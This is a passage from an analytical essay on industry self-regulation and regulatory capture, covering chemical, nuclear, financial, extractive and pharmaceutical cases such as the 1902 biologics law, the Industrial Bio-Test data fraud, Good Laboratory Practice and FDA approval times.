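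Responsible Care, the chemical manufacturers' programme, was much weaker. The manufacturers' association launched it in 1989, during a decade in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices, but they specify activities and let each company set its own targets. A firm could therefore meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

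One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and nobody outside had to verify the result. The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently broke the codes, but it had not expelled any for doing so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

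Companies were more likely to belong if they were larger, better known, or more polluting than others in their line of business. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. They had expected the more polluting firms to join, because such firms have more to learn from their peers and more need of a respectable label if something goes wrong. They found no evidence that members then cleaned up faster than non-members.

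The study did not cover inspections, so its results don't show whether regulators went easier on members. But leniency based on membership would have been a mistake, because members polluted more than average for their sector and improved no faster than non-members.

King and Lenox had data on firms from before the programme began and could follow each firm over time, so the members' worse starting point doesn't by itself explain the result. But comparing members with non-members would miss any benefit that spread to the whole industry, and the codes did ask members to help suppliers and customers improve. Jennifer Nash also observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy or dangerous, so the record of such codes may be weak evidence about industries with better reputations.

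The nuclear industry's equivalent could take stronger action against a poor performer. After the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a panel set up by President Carter recommended a new safety body, and the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO sends its own inspectors to every plant. In about 2011, there were 104 reactors at 66 sites, each inspected every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

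If a plant does badly, INPO can take its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a reactor down. King and Lenox report that INPO had done this twice. The NRC could then make its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable threat. Antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish each other, and a company that lost its membership could have kept making chemicals, as more than a thousand non-members already did. A standards body now planned for AI will also have to decide what happens to a member that fails.

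INPO's leaders told a presidential commission in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed the nuclear industry's safety and performance, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. They may be right, but their testimony is weak evidence that self-regulation was the cause. INPO covers every American operator, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and federal regulation continued alongside it. INPO's record also doesn't show whether the NRC inspects less because INPO exists.

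The commission was investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and wanted to know whether oil companies could copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* summarises its report. The commission argued that the whole industry's reputation depends on its worst performers, and that companies in both industries need government permission to operate. Both give good firms a reason to discipline bad ones. But only 26 utilities ran all the country's reactors, and the commission thought differences like this would make INPO hard to copy.

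The report also said that no government body could match private industry's depth of expertise. This gap is a good reason to let industry experts inspect plants, but it can also allow information capture to develop. The NRC could act on INPO's two warnings because it had its own inspectors. A regulator without them would have had to take the industry's word about every plant, including those INPO didn't report.

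King later drew a similar lesson in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside organisations or the threat of government regulation, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. The chemical industry moved some way towards this. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

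### When software counts the violations

Studies of self-policing often rely on violations that inspectors record. If an inspector likes a firm and overlooks its faults, the firm's record can improve even though its conduct hasn't. *Industry Self-regulation Under Government Intervention* (Mendoza, Dekker and Wielhouwer, 2019) avoids this problem. It examined all 8,655 firms in the Netherlands that sold or advised on products such as mortgages and life insurance. Each had to complete a yearly questionnaire for the financial regulator, whose software counted violations from particular combinations of answers. Firms could not easily tell which answers would incriminate them, and inspectors' goodwill did not affect the count.

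Firms that belonged to the industry's self-regulatory organisation or to a trade association had fewer violations. Voluntary steps, such as requesting an audit or attending a workshop, accounted for more of this link for trade associations than for the self-regulatory organisation, which worked under closer government control.

The study therefore offers some support for leniency towards members, although it doesn't measure whether the regulator gave them any. It is also more encouraging than the evidence on Responsible Care, since the trade associations were under less government control and their members still complied better. Mendoza and colleagues accounted for some differences between members and non-members by matching them closely and adjusting for earlier violations. But because membership was voluntary, they couldn't separate the effect of joining from the effect of being the kind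 of firm that wants to join. The firms also faced outside enforcement, because the regulator could fine them, warn the public about them or withdraw their licences.

### Paying to go first, then asking for a law

Tang, Elfenbein and Pasipanodya (2025), in *Self-regulation, corruption, and competitiveness in extractive industries*, studied oil and mining companies that backed the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, an anti-corruption scheme that promotes openness about what companies pay to governments. In highly corrupt countries, these companies at first became less able to win licences than competitors that had made no such commitment.

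The companies then campaigned for laws requiring everyone to report their payments. When governments passed such laws, the early supporters gained a substantial and lasting advantage over their competitors.

This sequence fits Denicolò's model of raising rivals' costs much better than forestalling. Governments put transparent and secretive companies under the same reporting duty, and the transparent ones did better under it, so their reward did not come from leniency.

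This is a case of companies influencing standards, perhaps for the better. The companies' gain doesn't make it capture, because a rule against hidden payments to corrupt officials plausibly serves the public as well.

The companies chose whether to support the initiative, so they may have differed from their competitors in other ways. But a lasting difference, such as better management, is less likely to explain the reversal in their fortunes, because it should have helped them both before and after the reporting laws. Any competing explanation has to involve something that changed at about the same time as the laws, such as a wider crackdown on bribery, which would also have helped companies that had already stopped relying on secret payments.

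## What did drug makers gain by inviting federal rules, and by resisting them?

Some American medicine makers sought federal regulation before oil and mining companies campaigned for reporting laws. In 1902 the largest makers of vaccines and antitoxins wanted the federal government to license their industry, and Congress passed the bill within three months of receiving it. Sixty years later, drug companies fought a much more demanding law and lost, then spent over a decade trying to limit further reform.

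The lawyer Terry Coleman reconstructed the first episode from government archives in *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics* (Food and Drug Law Journal, 2016).

### Why vaccine makers wanted a regulator

Biologics are medicines made from living things. In 1900 the two most important were smallpox vaccine, which producers collected from sores on infected calves, and diphtheria antitoxin, which was harder to make. To make the antitoxin, a laboratory grew diphtheria bacteria, killed and removed them, and injected the toxin they left behind into a horse. It raised the dose over weeks or months until the horse's blood was rich in antitoxin, then bled the horse and bottled the serum. To measure a batch's strength, staff injected guinea pigs with mixtures of toxin and serum and observed the effects.

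Public laboratories were the first to make diphtheria antitoxin in America. New York City began distributing it in January 1895, the federal Hygienic Laboratory followed soon after, and both helped companies learn the method. Parke, Davis & Co. of Detroit and H.K. Mulford of Philadelphia hired academic bacteriologists and became the first companies to make it. Mulford had been a pill maker. It hired Joseph McFarland of the University of Pennsylvania in 1894 and had an antitoxin on sale a year later (Emrich, 2015, *Diphtheria Antitoxin, Biologicals, and the Growth of Mulford and Lederle Laboratories*). No law required these companies to employ scientists. People who can make a serum can usually test one too, so oversight infrastructure probably cost the companies little extra.

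In late 1901, children in two cities died of tetanus after treatment. In St. Louis, the city health department made its own antitoxin with a part-time bacteriologist, a janitor and horses stabled at the poor house. One horse developed tetanus a few days after staff bled it. They labelled its serum with the date of an earlier bleeding and sent it out without testing it on guinea pigs, and thirteen children died.

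In Camden, New Jersey, about 80 people caught tetanus after smallpox vaccination and 11 died. Almost all the vaccine had come from Mulford. The city's board of health found no contaminated vaccine and concluded that the wounds had become infected later, when the scabs came off, but many doctors were unconvinced. McFarland, whom Mulford had hired seven years earlier, studied 95 cases of tetanus after vaccination and wrote that the number in 1901 was "out of all proportion" to anything seen before. The Hygienic Laboratory then tested vaccine from various manufacturers and found "immense numbers of bacteria". Mulford had hired bacteriologists early but still came under suspicion, and careless amateurs were not the only makers whose vaccine was contaminated.

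After the deaths, doctors and officials debated whether governments should inspect the manufacturers or take over production themselves. A government takeover was a real possibility. In June 1902, the Massachusetts board of health recommended that the state make smallpox vaccine and give it away. The US Department of Agriculture was already giving farmers free vaccine against blackleg, a disease of cattle and sheep. Parke-Davis had complained about this through Senator James McMillan of Michigan, who told the department that it should no more distribute serum than pitchforks, but the department continued. Mulford had sued several times to stop governments from making biologics.

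The companies were therefore attempting a variation on forestalling. They welcomed a law because a federal licence might reassure the public enough to prevent something much worse for them.

### What the records show, and what Coleman infers

Senator John Spooner introduced the bill on 4 April 1902, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 1 July. It barred the sale of vaccines, serums and antitoxins across state lines unless they came from an establishment licensed each year by the Public Health Service (PHS), which ran the Hygienic Laboratory. Congress passed the bill without hearings, floor debate or recorded votes. Spooner was one of four senators who controlled the Senate and were generally hostile to regulating business. They blocked the Food and Drugs Act, which some industries opposed, until 1906.

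Coleman argues that the big manufacturers and the PHS arranged the bill together, but his evidence is circumstantial because the PHS's papers on it are no longer in the archives. He finds it inconceivable that such a Congress would have acted so quickly unless the industry was begging for regulation. The bill also went to McMillan's committee on the District of Columbia, although it belonged with the Commerce Committee. The District's medical society endorsed it, mentioning the deaths in St. Louis, where the city had made the serum, but not those in Camden. Coleman thinks the society wanted to avoid embarrassing the companies behind the bill. In 1917 a PHS official told manufacturers that the law had substituted regulation for government manufacture.

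All this is strong evidence that the industry wanted the law and that powerful senators helped pass it, but weaker evidence of who approached whom. Coleman suggests that Parke-Davis went to McMillan, who won over the Senate's leaders, but he offers this only as a plausible scenario. In its annual report for 1902, the PHS acknowledged that it had been considering such a bill and had advised the medical society, but added that nobody had submitted the bill to it for a report.

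The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took over the regulation of biologics in 1972. Its official centenary history, *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002), goes straight from the St. Louis deaths to the act of Congress, leaving out the companies.

### The Parke-Davis letter

The best surviving evidence of what the companies wanted is a letter that Parke-Davis sent to the PHS on 9 August 1902, less than six weeks after the law passed. "As you are perhaps aware, the regulations cannot be too stringent for us," it told the agency. Coleman takes the opening words as a sign that the two had already talked. The company suggested requirements for:

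- "expert, skillful and scholarly scientists" on the staff, as well as an expert veterinarian
- examination of the animals
- modern, sanitary buildings
- "very rigid and searching tests for purity and safety" before release

Parke-Davis already employed scientists, so it could expect these rules to cost it less than they cost small producers. This fits the model of raising rivals' costs. But a company that needed the public to trust its licence would also want the licence to be hard to get. Coleman thinks it is impossible to separate the two motives.

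The letter suggests that Parke-Davis influenced the standards, but the PHS did not simply adopt the company's list. According to Coleman, the first regulations, which took effect in August 1903, set out procedures for licensing and inspection but no standards for manufacturing. FDA says they did require a qualified scientist to supervise production, which would mean that one of the company's suggestions was in force from the start. In 1906 the PHS ordered manufacturers to test every lot of smallpox vaccine for microbes, including tetanus, and in 1909 it added more manufacturing rules. The testing rule resembles what Parke-Davis had proposed, but the Hygienic Laboratory had found vaccines full of bacteria months before the company wrote, so the agency would have had good reason to require tests anyway.

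The industry's influence is clearer on potency. The act barely addressed how strong an antitoxin had to be. Antitoxin makers and the pharmacists' association helped bring about a standard by asking the PHS for a serum against which companies could measure their own. A government laboratory produced the standard serum, and the PHS began issuing it in April 1905.

### Who gained from the 1902 law?

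Some producers closed under the new system. The Surgeon General, who headed the PHS, reported that inspectors had visited ten plants and recommended licensing six and refusing four. Two of the four corrected their faults, and eight American establishments eventually received licences. Several others closed rather than face an inspection. *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)* reports that four firms went out of business.

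The remaining companies had fewer competitors and could print a federal licence number on their labels. But the 1903 regulations required the PHS to buy licensed products on the open market and test them, rather than rely on the companies' word. If a product failed a test, the company had 15 days to correct the problem before its licence could be suspended, and 60 days before it could be revoked.

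The public gained too, because contamination of vaccines fell greatly. Before the act, vaccination often left people with arms too sore to work for days or weeks, and this became unusual. Coleman gives no figures and relies largely on articles by PHS officials describing the results of their own programme. But the improvement is plausible, since inspectors had turned away or shut out the worst plants and companies now had to test for the bacteria that caused the trouble.

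The law only partly succeeded in keeping governments out of the business. New York City stopped selling antitoxin outside the city in 1903, and Emrich says that pressure from drug manufacturers helped end the city's production. But Massachusetts expanded its own manufacturing, and North Carolina began making typhoid vaccine in 1913 because commercial biologics were expensive. In 1904 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* complained about an "antitoxin trust" that had supposedly raised prices unreasonably. When its editor asked whether the federal government might make antitoxin instead, the Surgeon General advised against it.

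Under the act, the government certified good factories, as manufacturers wanted, but the PHS had no clear power to refuse a licence because a product didn't work. This gap also suited the manufacturers, since a licence number could help to sell a useless medicine. The PHS tried to limit the damage by interpreting the act narrowly, so that fewer products qualified for a licence.

The companies' enthusiasm for strict regulation had limits. In 1914 the manufacturers' association opposed a bill, introduced at the PHS's request, that would have created criminal penalties for selling contaminated biologics and given the agency explicit power to set standards for purity and potency. Most of the bill matched what the PHS was already doing. The association feared that the PHS would force companies to reveal trade secrets and deny licences to ineffective products, although the bill did not mention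 effectiveness. It took more than two years for the companies to drop their objections and the House to pass the bill, and the Senate never took it up.

Even so, the PHS later built a check that did not depend on trusting manufacturers. In 1917, amid fears that German spies might contaminate medicines, the Surgeon General asked whether his laboratory should test biologics before they went on sale. The laboratory's director, George McCoy, saw no need to test them all, but chose three serums that companies made less well than their developer, the Rockefeller Institute. The PHS doubted that it could legally order companies to wait for its approval, so it asked them to do so voluntarily, and they agreed. By 1932 the agency was applying this system, called lot release, to every biologic.

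Lot release is good evidence against information capture, since the regulator had its own laboratory and could contradict the company's results. In 1954, government tests contributed to 1,187 of 1,831 release decisions, and the Public Health Service based the rest on the manufacturers' own results. The system still failed in 1955, when two batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus and more than 260 people contracted polio.

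### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

Until 1938, manufacturers could sell most other drugs without proving they were safe. The year before, 107 people had died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an antibacterial drug. Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. They still did not have to show that it worked.

Senator Estes Kefauver tried to change this as part of an investigation into drug prices. His bill was nearly dead by the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a drug taken during pregnancy, had caused severe limb deformities in thousands of European babies. Congress passed the Drug Amendments that October. Companies now needed the FDA's approval before testing a new drug on people, and "substantial evidence" that it worked before selling it. The evidence rule also covered drugs already on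 the market, and it gave the FDA much the same power that vaccine makers had wrongly suspected the PHS of seeking in 1914.

Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform* uses archives and trade publications to show that the industry turned to doctors after failing to stop the law. Companies had funded academic research for decades, and many physicians disliked the idea of a federal agency deciding which drugs worked. Researchers also complained about the paperwork. Eli Lilly's medical director said in 1963 that the number of investigators registered with the company had halved in two years.

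Some in the industry spoke openly about what they hoped to gain from the alliance. In a 1964 speech to an industry audience, Daniel Shaw of Wyeth Laboratories sorted academic researchers into friends, the indifferent and "academic prigs". He wanted the friends to practise a "third-person sell" on the FDA. The prigs were the industry's harshest critics, but they had prestige, so he recommended patiently winning them over through joint committees.

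The industry's trade association had already set up and paid for one such committee, the Commission on Drug Safety, in the summer of 1962. About half its members came from companies and half from universities. One had been director of the FDA's drug division and now ran a drug company. The commission recommended a permanent body of experts to advise the government, which the commission's chairman likened to a supreme court. The commission's members recognised that people would doubt the objectivity of a body funded by industry, so they took the idea to the National Academy of Sciences.

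The Academy set up the Drug Research Board at the end of 1963, with funding from the National Institutes of Health. Its members were senior scientists from industry and academic medicine, and many of the academics had ties to companies. The board argued that anybody with enough experience of drugs to be useful would almost inevitably have worked with the industry. The FDA's commissioner promised not to raise conflict-of-interest concerns about anyone it chose.

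### What the alliance blocked

This arrangement looks prone to information capture, yet the board's drug reviews led the FDA to remove about 300 drugs from sale and order changes to the labels of others. The 1962 law required the FDA to review about 4,000 drugs that had come onto the market since 1938. The agency lacked the staff, so in 1966 it asked the board for help, which gave the board a chance to protect the industry's existing products. The board recruited nearly 200 academic physicians, who sat on 30 panels and finished in three years.

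The agency had relied on outside experts with links to companies and still reached conclusions that led those companies to lose products. That would be hard to explain if the board had simply been an arm of the industry. Tobbell also denies that the board was a straightforward proxy for the industry and notes that its members often disagreed. The outcome doesn't prove the reviewers were neutral, because stricter reviewers might have rejected more.

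They were more useful to the industry on generic drugs, the cheaper copies sold under a medicine's chemical name. Kefauver, and later Senator Gaylord Nelson, wanted to make doctors prescribe generics where they existed. The leaders of the efficacy review objected that two pills with the same ingredient might not deliver it to the bloodstream equally well. They opposed compulsory generic prescribing until the FDA required generic manufacturers to prove that their pills did, a requirement they supported. Alfred Gilman, a Yale pharmacologist who chaired the review, told Nelson's subcommittee that many generics would disappear if they faced the same demands as branded drugs.

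A government task force thought the experts had "grossly exaggerated" the danger. But the experts had some evidence. Nine brands of an important antibiotic had recently left the market because they did not reliably produce adequate levels in patients' blood, even though the FDA had tested every batch. Nelson's bills never got out of committee. In 1972 he cited the board's paper on the subject and added a requirement for data on how each drug performed in the body, which suggests the board had at least partly persuaded him.

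The alliance had a mixed record by the 1980s:

| Proposal or law | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Proof that drugs work (1962) | Became law despite the industry's resistance |
| Review of older drugs | The FDA withdrew about 300 |
| Compulsory generic prescribing | Never passed |
| A federal centre to test all new drugs | Never passed |
| Shorter drug patents | Never passed |
| Letting pharmacists substitute generics | No federal law, but every state passed one by the mid-1980s |

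The evidence of intent is excellent by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because executives described their plans in speeches. The evidence that the board changed the outcome is weaker, because the trade association and the American Medical Association were lobbying against the same bills, and ambitious bills often fail anyway. People also disagreed about what the public interest required, since compulsory generics would have saved patients money but might have given some of them pills that didn't work. This is weak capture at most, because the public kept the benefits of the 1962 law and the industry only limited what reformers could add to it.

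The two laws also differ in whose standard they imposed. The 1902 act rewarded abilities that the leading vaccine makers already had. In 1962 Congress made companies prove that their existing drugs worked, which many had never had to do, and hundreds of drugs failed the review.

### Industrial Bio-Test

Drug and pesticide companies had to supply evidence of safety, but they could pay another firm to produce it. Joseph Calandra founded Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) near Chicago in 1953 to do this work. IBT grew as federal requirements grew, and eventually conducted 35 to 40 percent of America's toxicology tests.

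The Amicus Journal's *Faking it* (1983) uses grand jury testimony to describe the laboratory. In one animal room, a faulty automatic watering system kept the rodents wet and flooded the floor. Staff called the room "The Swamp", and 80 percent of the animals there died in one two-year study. Elsewhere, test animals escaped and bred with wild ones, and technicians hunted them with bottles of chloroform. During one hunt, the fumes killed dozens of caged mice from an experiment, but the experiment continued.

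IBT hid such problems by inventing results. For the chemical company Chemagro, it was supposed to feed a weedkiller and an insecticide to mice for 18 months. According to a technician, Philip Smith, the tests went wrong in several ways:

1. So many mice died that a manager, Paul Wright, ordered 1,000 replacements and told staff not to record them.
2. IBT killed the mice after 14 months without telling Chemagro.
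3. Wright gave Smith a table showing that hardly any mice had died early.
4. Too few mice survived in the comparison group, so another manager used results from a different experiment, in which staff had painted a chemical on the animals' skin instead of feeding it to them.

Canadian officials became suspicious and asked for the raw data. Smith spent much of the next four or five months inventing records to match the false table, and both Canada and the EPA accepted them. The EPA later rejected the tests and had the manufacturer repeat them, and the new studies satisfied its toxicologists. False evidence left a product's safety unknown, but did not necessarily mean that the product was dangerous.

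Some clients may have known that IBT's tests were unreliable. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) uses internal company documents to examine Monsanto, IBT's largest customer. Monsanto made polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals that scientists were finding in wildlife worldwide, and had sold them for decades without testing their long-term health effects. It hired IBT to run those tests in 1969. When a draft report in 1975 called one of the chemicals "slightly tumorigenic", a Monsanto manager asked IBT to say instead that it did not appear to cause cancer, and Calandra agreed. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and later returned.

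Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses against Monsanto in lawsuits over PCBs, so they have a stake in the dispute. But the company's own papers support much of their case. In 1973 Monsanto credited its animal studies with persuading government agencies to allow restricted use of PCBs to continue. Neither the public nor the regulators could tell how reliable such tests were, so a company could get lighter regulation from results that had been partly made up.

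The scheme began to come to light in 1976, when FDA staff noticed inconsistent data in an IBT study. The following year Monsanto executives asked IBT's president whether the problems amounted to fraud, and he said he guessed they did. In 1981 a grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two colleagues over false research reports, and in 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted all but Calandra. By then, auditors had found that companies had used more than 10,000 IBT studies to register products. The auditors judged the great majority of the most important ones invalid.

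### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA had found similar failings at the drug company G.D. Searle, and it responded with the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, which govern how laboratories conduct and record safety studies. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* divides the rules into quality assurance, standard operating procedures and study protocols. A laboratory must write down its plan for each study, put one person in charge, keep the raw data and have a separate unit check the work. Someone who doubted a table of deaths like Wright's could then use the records to trace every mouse.

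The FDA published the first draft itself in November 1976. It allowed 120 days for comments, held public hearings and answered objections in 253 numbered items, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Follow up letter to CDRH Director Daniel Schultz*. Any influence the laboratories and their clients had should therefore show up in the changes between the draft and the final rule. Some of the FDA's answers in the Federal Register (1978) were:

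| Request | FDA's answer |
|---|---|
| Leave out tests of whether a product works | Agreed |
| Leave out diagnostic tests that never touch a patient | Agreed |
| Drop laboratories' duty to let clients inspect them | Agreed |
| Leave out medical devices | Refused, because material from implants can leak into the body |
| Keep only data that contribute substantially to a study | Refused, because inspectors must be able to reconstruct the whole study |
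| Exempt laboratories that offer rare, specialised tests | Refused |
| Let clients accompany inspectors and control access to data | Refused, because it would be unworkable |

The FDA conceded mostly on which studies the rules should cover. It kept the requirements that would have made IBT's methods difficult, including unannounced inspections, which it said encouraged laboratories to comply. The public did better than Wagner's figures on air pollution rules would suggest, although we can't tell from a handful of answers how the whole rule changed.

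The FDA dropped the duty to admit clients because it accepted the argument that this was a matter for private contracts, and it advised clients to write inspection rights into theirs. A client might have caught IBT, but IBT's history suggests that clients were poor inspectors. Executives from the drug company Syntex toured the laboratory before hiring it to test an arthritis drug, and did not learn until 1976 that IBT had ended the study two months early. Federal investigators found evidence that Monsanto had known of problems in two of its studies before it sent the reports to the government.

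The rules took effect in June 1979. In 1984 the FDA proposed simplifying them, citing the industry's good record of compliance, and its final rule in 1987 gave laboratories more flexibility. This resembles cooperative regulation, but the FDA eased the rules for all laboratories, not just those that had behaved well. It also relied on its own inspections, unlike the regulators who had accepted IBT's reports.

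GLP also spread abroad. *35 Years of GLP in Germany* (Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, 2026) describes how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, based its principles on the FDA's 1976 text. In 1981 its members agreed to accept each other's safety data if laboratories followed the principles. West Germany recommended in 1983 that its laboratories adopt them voluntarily so that the United States would recognise German approvals. The principles became compulsory there seven years later. Laboratories that adopted the principles early therefore had a commercial reason, unrelated to winning an inspector's goodwill. By 2025, 45 countries were taking part in the system.

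### Honest records and who pays for the tests

Good records make fraud harder, but they can't make a badly designed experiment informative. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* argues that regulators confused good record-keeping with good experimental design in the case of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. American and European agencies gave special weight to two industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practices (GLP) rules, and much less to hundreds of government-funded studies that did not. In a later exchange, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) said in *Good Laboratory Practices* that they did not object to the rules' original purpose of reducing fraud by contract laboratories.

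Defenders of the agencies reply that GLP studies are easier for regulators to check than much academic research. *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* points out that officials can audit the raw data and reach their own conclusions. IBT's regulators would have benefited from this, but it helps only with the experiments that companies choose to run. If agencies discount studies that don't follow GLP, and universities rarely follow it, industry will supply most of the evidence that counts. That would be a form of information capture, even if every company reported its results honestly.

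ENSSER, a European network of scientists, criticises governments for responding to the IBT scandal with a quality system instead of setting up independent testing. American reformers had tried to set it up in the 1970s, when Nelson and his allies proposed the federal centre that would have tested all new drugs, but the industry and its medical allies helped to defeat the proposal. The centre would have prevented companies from choosing who tested their drugs and negotiating the wording of the reports. It would still have needed its own inspectors, because government clients had also failed to notice what was happening at IBT. The Pentagon paid the laboratory more than $8 million to study irradiated beef, and the FDA itself bought four tests there in 1974.

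## Do experienced drug firms win faster approvals, and is that capture?

Drug companies choose and pay for most of their own tests, which makes the FDA's review of the results important. An extra year of review costs a company a year of sales. The agency knows some applicants far better than others, since a large manufacturer may have submitted dozens of drugs while a start-up may have submitted none.

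Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, found that review times differed between firms in decisions made between 1990 and 1992, even after allowing for differences between the drugs. Reviews were shorter for companies with more employees, more past applications, fewer lines of business, and more research for their size. Olson thinks reviewers take these traits as signs of a firm's reputation or the quality of its application, and so worry less about approving a dangerous or useless drug.

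### How much faster?

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) followed 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Most earlier researchers had counted only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, which left out many of the small firms' failures. Including unapproved drugs more than doubled the estimated advantage of size. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved over 40 percent of the drugs from the largest firms and only 15 percent of those from the smallest. About a quarter of the smallest firms' drugs never won approval.

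The study estimated how various differences between firms and drugs affected the expected time to approval, which averaged about two years for approved drugs:

| Difference | Change in expected approval time |
|---|---|
| Annual sales of $5.8 billion instead of $2.1 billion | 2 months shorter |
| Six more earlier submissions | 3 months shorter |
| Firm created by a merger | 7 months shorter |
| Foreign firm instead of American | 2 months shorter |
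| Firm 51 years older | 3 months longer |
| Tenth drug for a disease instead of the first | 2 months longer |

Some of these estimates are shaky. The penalty for arriving tenth disappears when the analysis controls for broad disease categories, and the foreign firms' advantage shrinks as more variables are added.

The link with past submissions held up better. When Carpenter and colleagues added the number of past submissions to the analysis, the apparent effect of sales fell by about 30 percent. When they also added mergers, the total drop was as much as 55 percent. Another 15 to 20 percent of the large firms' advantage came from what they call disease politics (how well patients organise and how much press coverage their disease gets). Large firms seem to be better at developing drugs for diseases that attract attention.

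However, familiarity explains much less of the advantage in later years. Controlling for submissions and mergers cuts the effect of sales by over 60 percent for drugs reviewed before a 1992 law that changed how the FDA worked, but by only 7 percent for drugs reviewed afterwards. Large firms kept their advantage after the law, and something other than the number of drugs they had submitted must account for most of it.

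It is also unclear whether the firm or the FDA was learning. A company that has filed 20 applications knows what reviewers want, and may write a better application next time. Carpenter and colleagues think the FDA's learning about the firm matters more, because past submissions made a bigger difference for newly merged firms. These firms kept their experienced regulatory staff, but the agency had to work out what the combined company was like. The evidence is reasonable but indirect, and they admit it isn't definitive.

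### What happened to lobbying as an explanation

If large firms get faster reviews because of political influence, the firms that spend most on lobbying should get the fastest reviews. Carpenter and colleagues found that more lobbying was associated with faster reviews, but when they controlled for past submissions, the estimated effect fell by about two thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

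They also tried to account for the possibility that firms lobby because of how the FDA treats them, by predicting each firm's lobbying from features that should not directly affect its reviews, such as how concentrated its ownership was. They found no effect in most of these versions either, but a small one remained when they used the share of a firm's drugs still in early development.

The results for foreign and older firms are also evidence against capture. Foreign companies can't legally contribute to American election campaigns, and old American companies have had decades to build political connections, yet foreign firms got faster approvals and older firms got slower ones. Foreign firms may just have brought better drugs to the United States, as Olson suspected.

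The lobbying test has serious limits. Spending figures were available only from 1997, so the study used figures from 1997 and 1998 to represent firms' influence as far back as 1979. Companies also lobby mainly over research funding and the rules for clinical trials, and rarely over a single review. The study would miss any favours they won on funding or rules. The test gives fairly good reason to doubt that firms bought quick approvals, but little evidence on whether they influenced the rules.

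### Protection without capture

Suppose that no firm had any influence over the FDA. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows mathematically that large, established firms could still get faster approvals. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agency doesn't know how dangerous a new drug is, but trial results gradually improve its estimate.
2. Approving a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation for protecting the public, and withdrawing the drug later doesn't repair the damage.
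3. Waiting is costly too, because patients and companies press for a decision.
4. The agency therefore approves a drug once its estimated danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is strict while the agency is very uncertain, since waiting could still teach it a lot, and relaxes as the uncertainty shrinks.
5. Some firms make safer drugs than others. The agency can't observe this directly, but it learns a little from every drug a firm submits.
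6. The agency therefore begins a familiar firm's next review with less uncertainty, and on average reaches a decision to approve sooner.

The agency in this model has no preference between firms. It waits because more information might prevent a mistake it can't undo, not because it dislikes uncertainty itself.

Let s be the amount by which drugs vary in danger, v the agency's uncertainty about the firm, and σ² the amount of random noise in the trial results. After a review of length t, the agency's remaining uncertainty about the drug is

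S(t) = 1 / [1/(s + v) + t/σ²].

For a newcomer, v equals 1. For a firm with M approved drugs and none pending, it falls to 1/(1 + M), so nine approved drugs reduce it to 0.1.

A small example shows how this affects approval times. Let s and σ² both equal 1, and measure t in years. Four companies submit equally dangerous drugs, and every trial gives a danger score of 5.0, which is also the average for all drugs. Carpenter's threshold is complicated, so suppose the agency approves a drug once its estimated danger plus the remaining uncertainty falls to 5.5. The agency starts with an estimate that reflects the firm's record and updates it as results arrive.

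| Firm | First estimate of danger | Initial uncertainty | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 5.0 | 2.0 | 18 months |
| Nine past drugs, average record | 5.0 | 1.1 | 13 months |
| Nine past drugs, slightly poor record | 5.1 | 1.1 | 15 months |
| Nine past drugs, bad record | 5.5 | 1.1 | 24 months |

The familiar firm with an average record gets approval five months sooner than the newcomer. The familiar firm with a slightly poor record gets it almost three months sooner than the newcomer, although the drugs are identical and the agency has reason to expect the newcomer's to be a little safer. To an outsider this would look like favouritism. A bad enough record outweighs familiarity, though, and the firm that has one waits longest.

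### Why the first drug for a disease gets a quicker review

In Carpenter's model, companies that reach a disease first also have an advantage, because patients who already have a treatment put less pressure on the agency to approve another. If a disease has 100,000 sufferers and the first drug helps 60 percent of them, approving it satisfies 60,000 people. A second drug that helps 60 percent of the remaining 40,000 satisfies only 24,000. Even if the second drug helped 80 percent, it would satisfy only 32,000, so the agency would still have less reason to hurry. The agency would have more reason to hurry the second drug only if the improvement were large enough, for instance if the first drug helped 10 percent and the second 90 percent.

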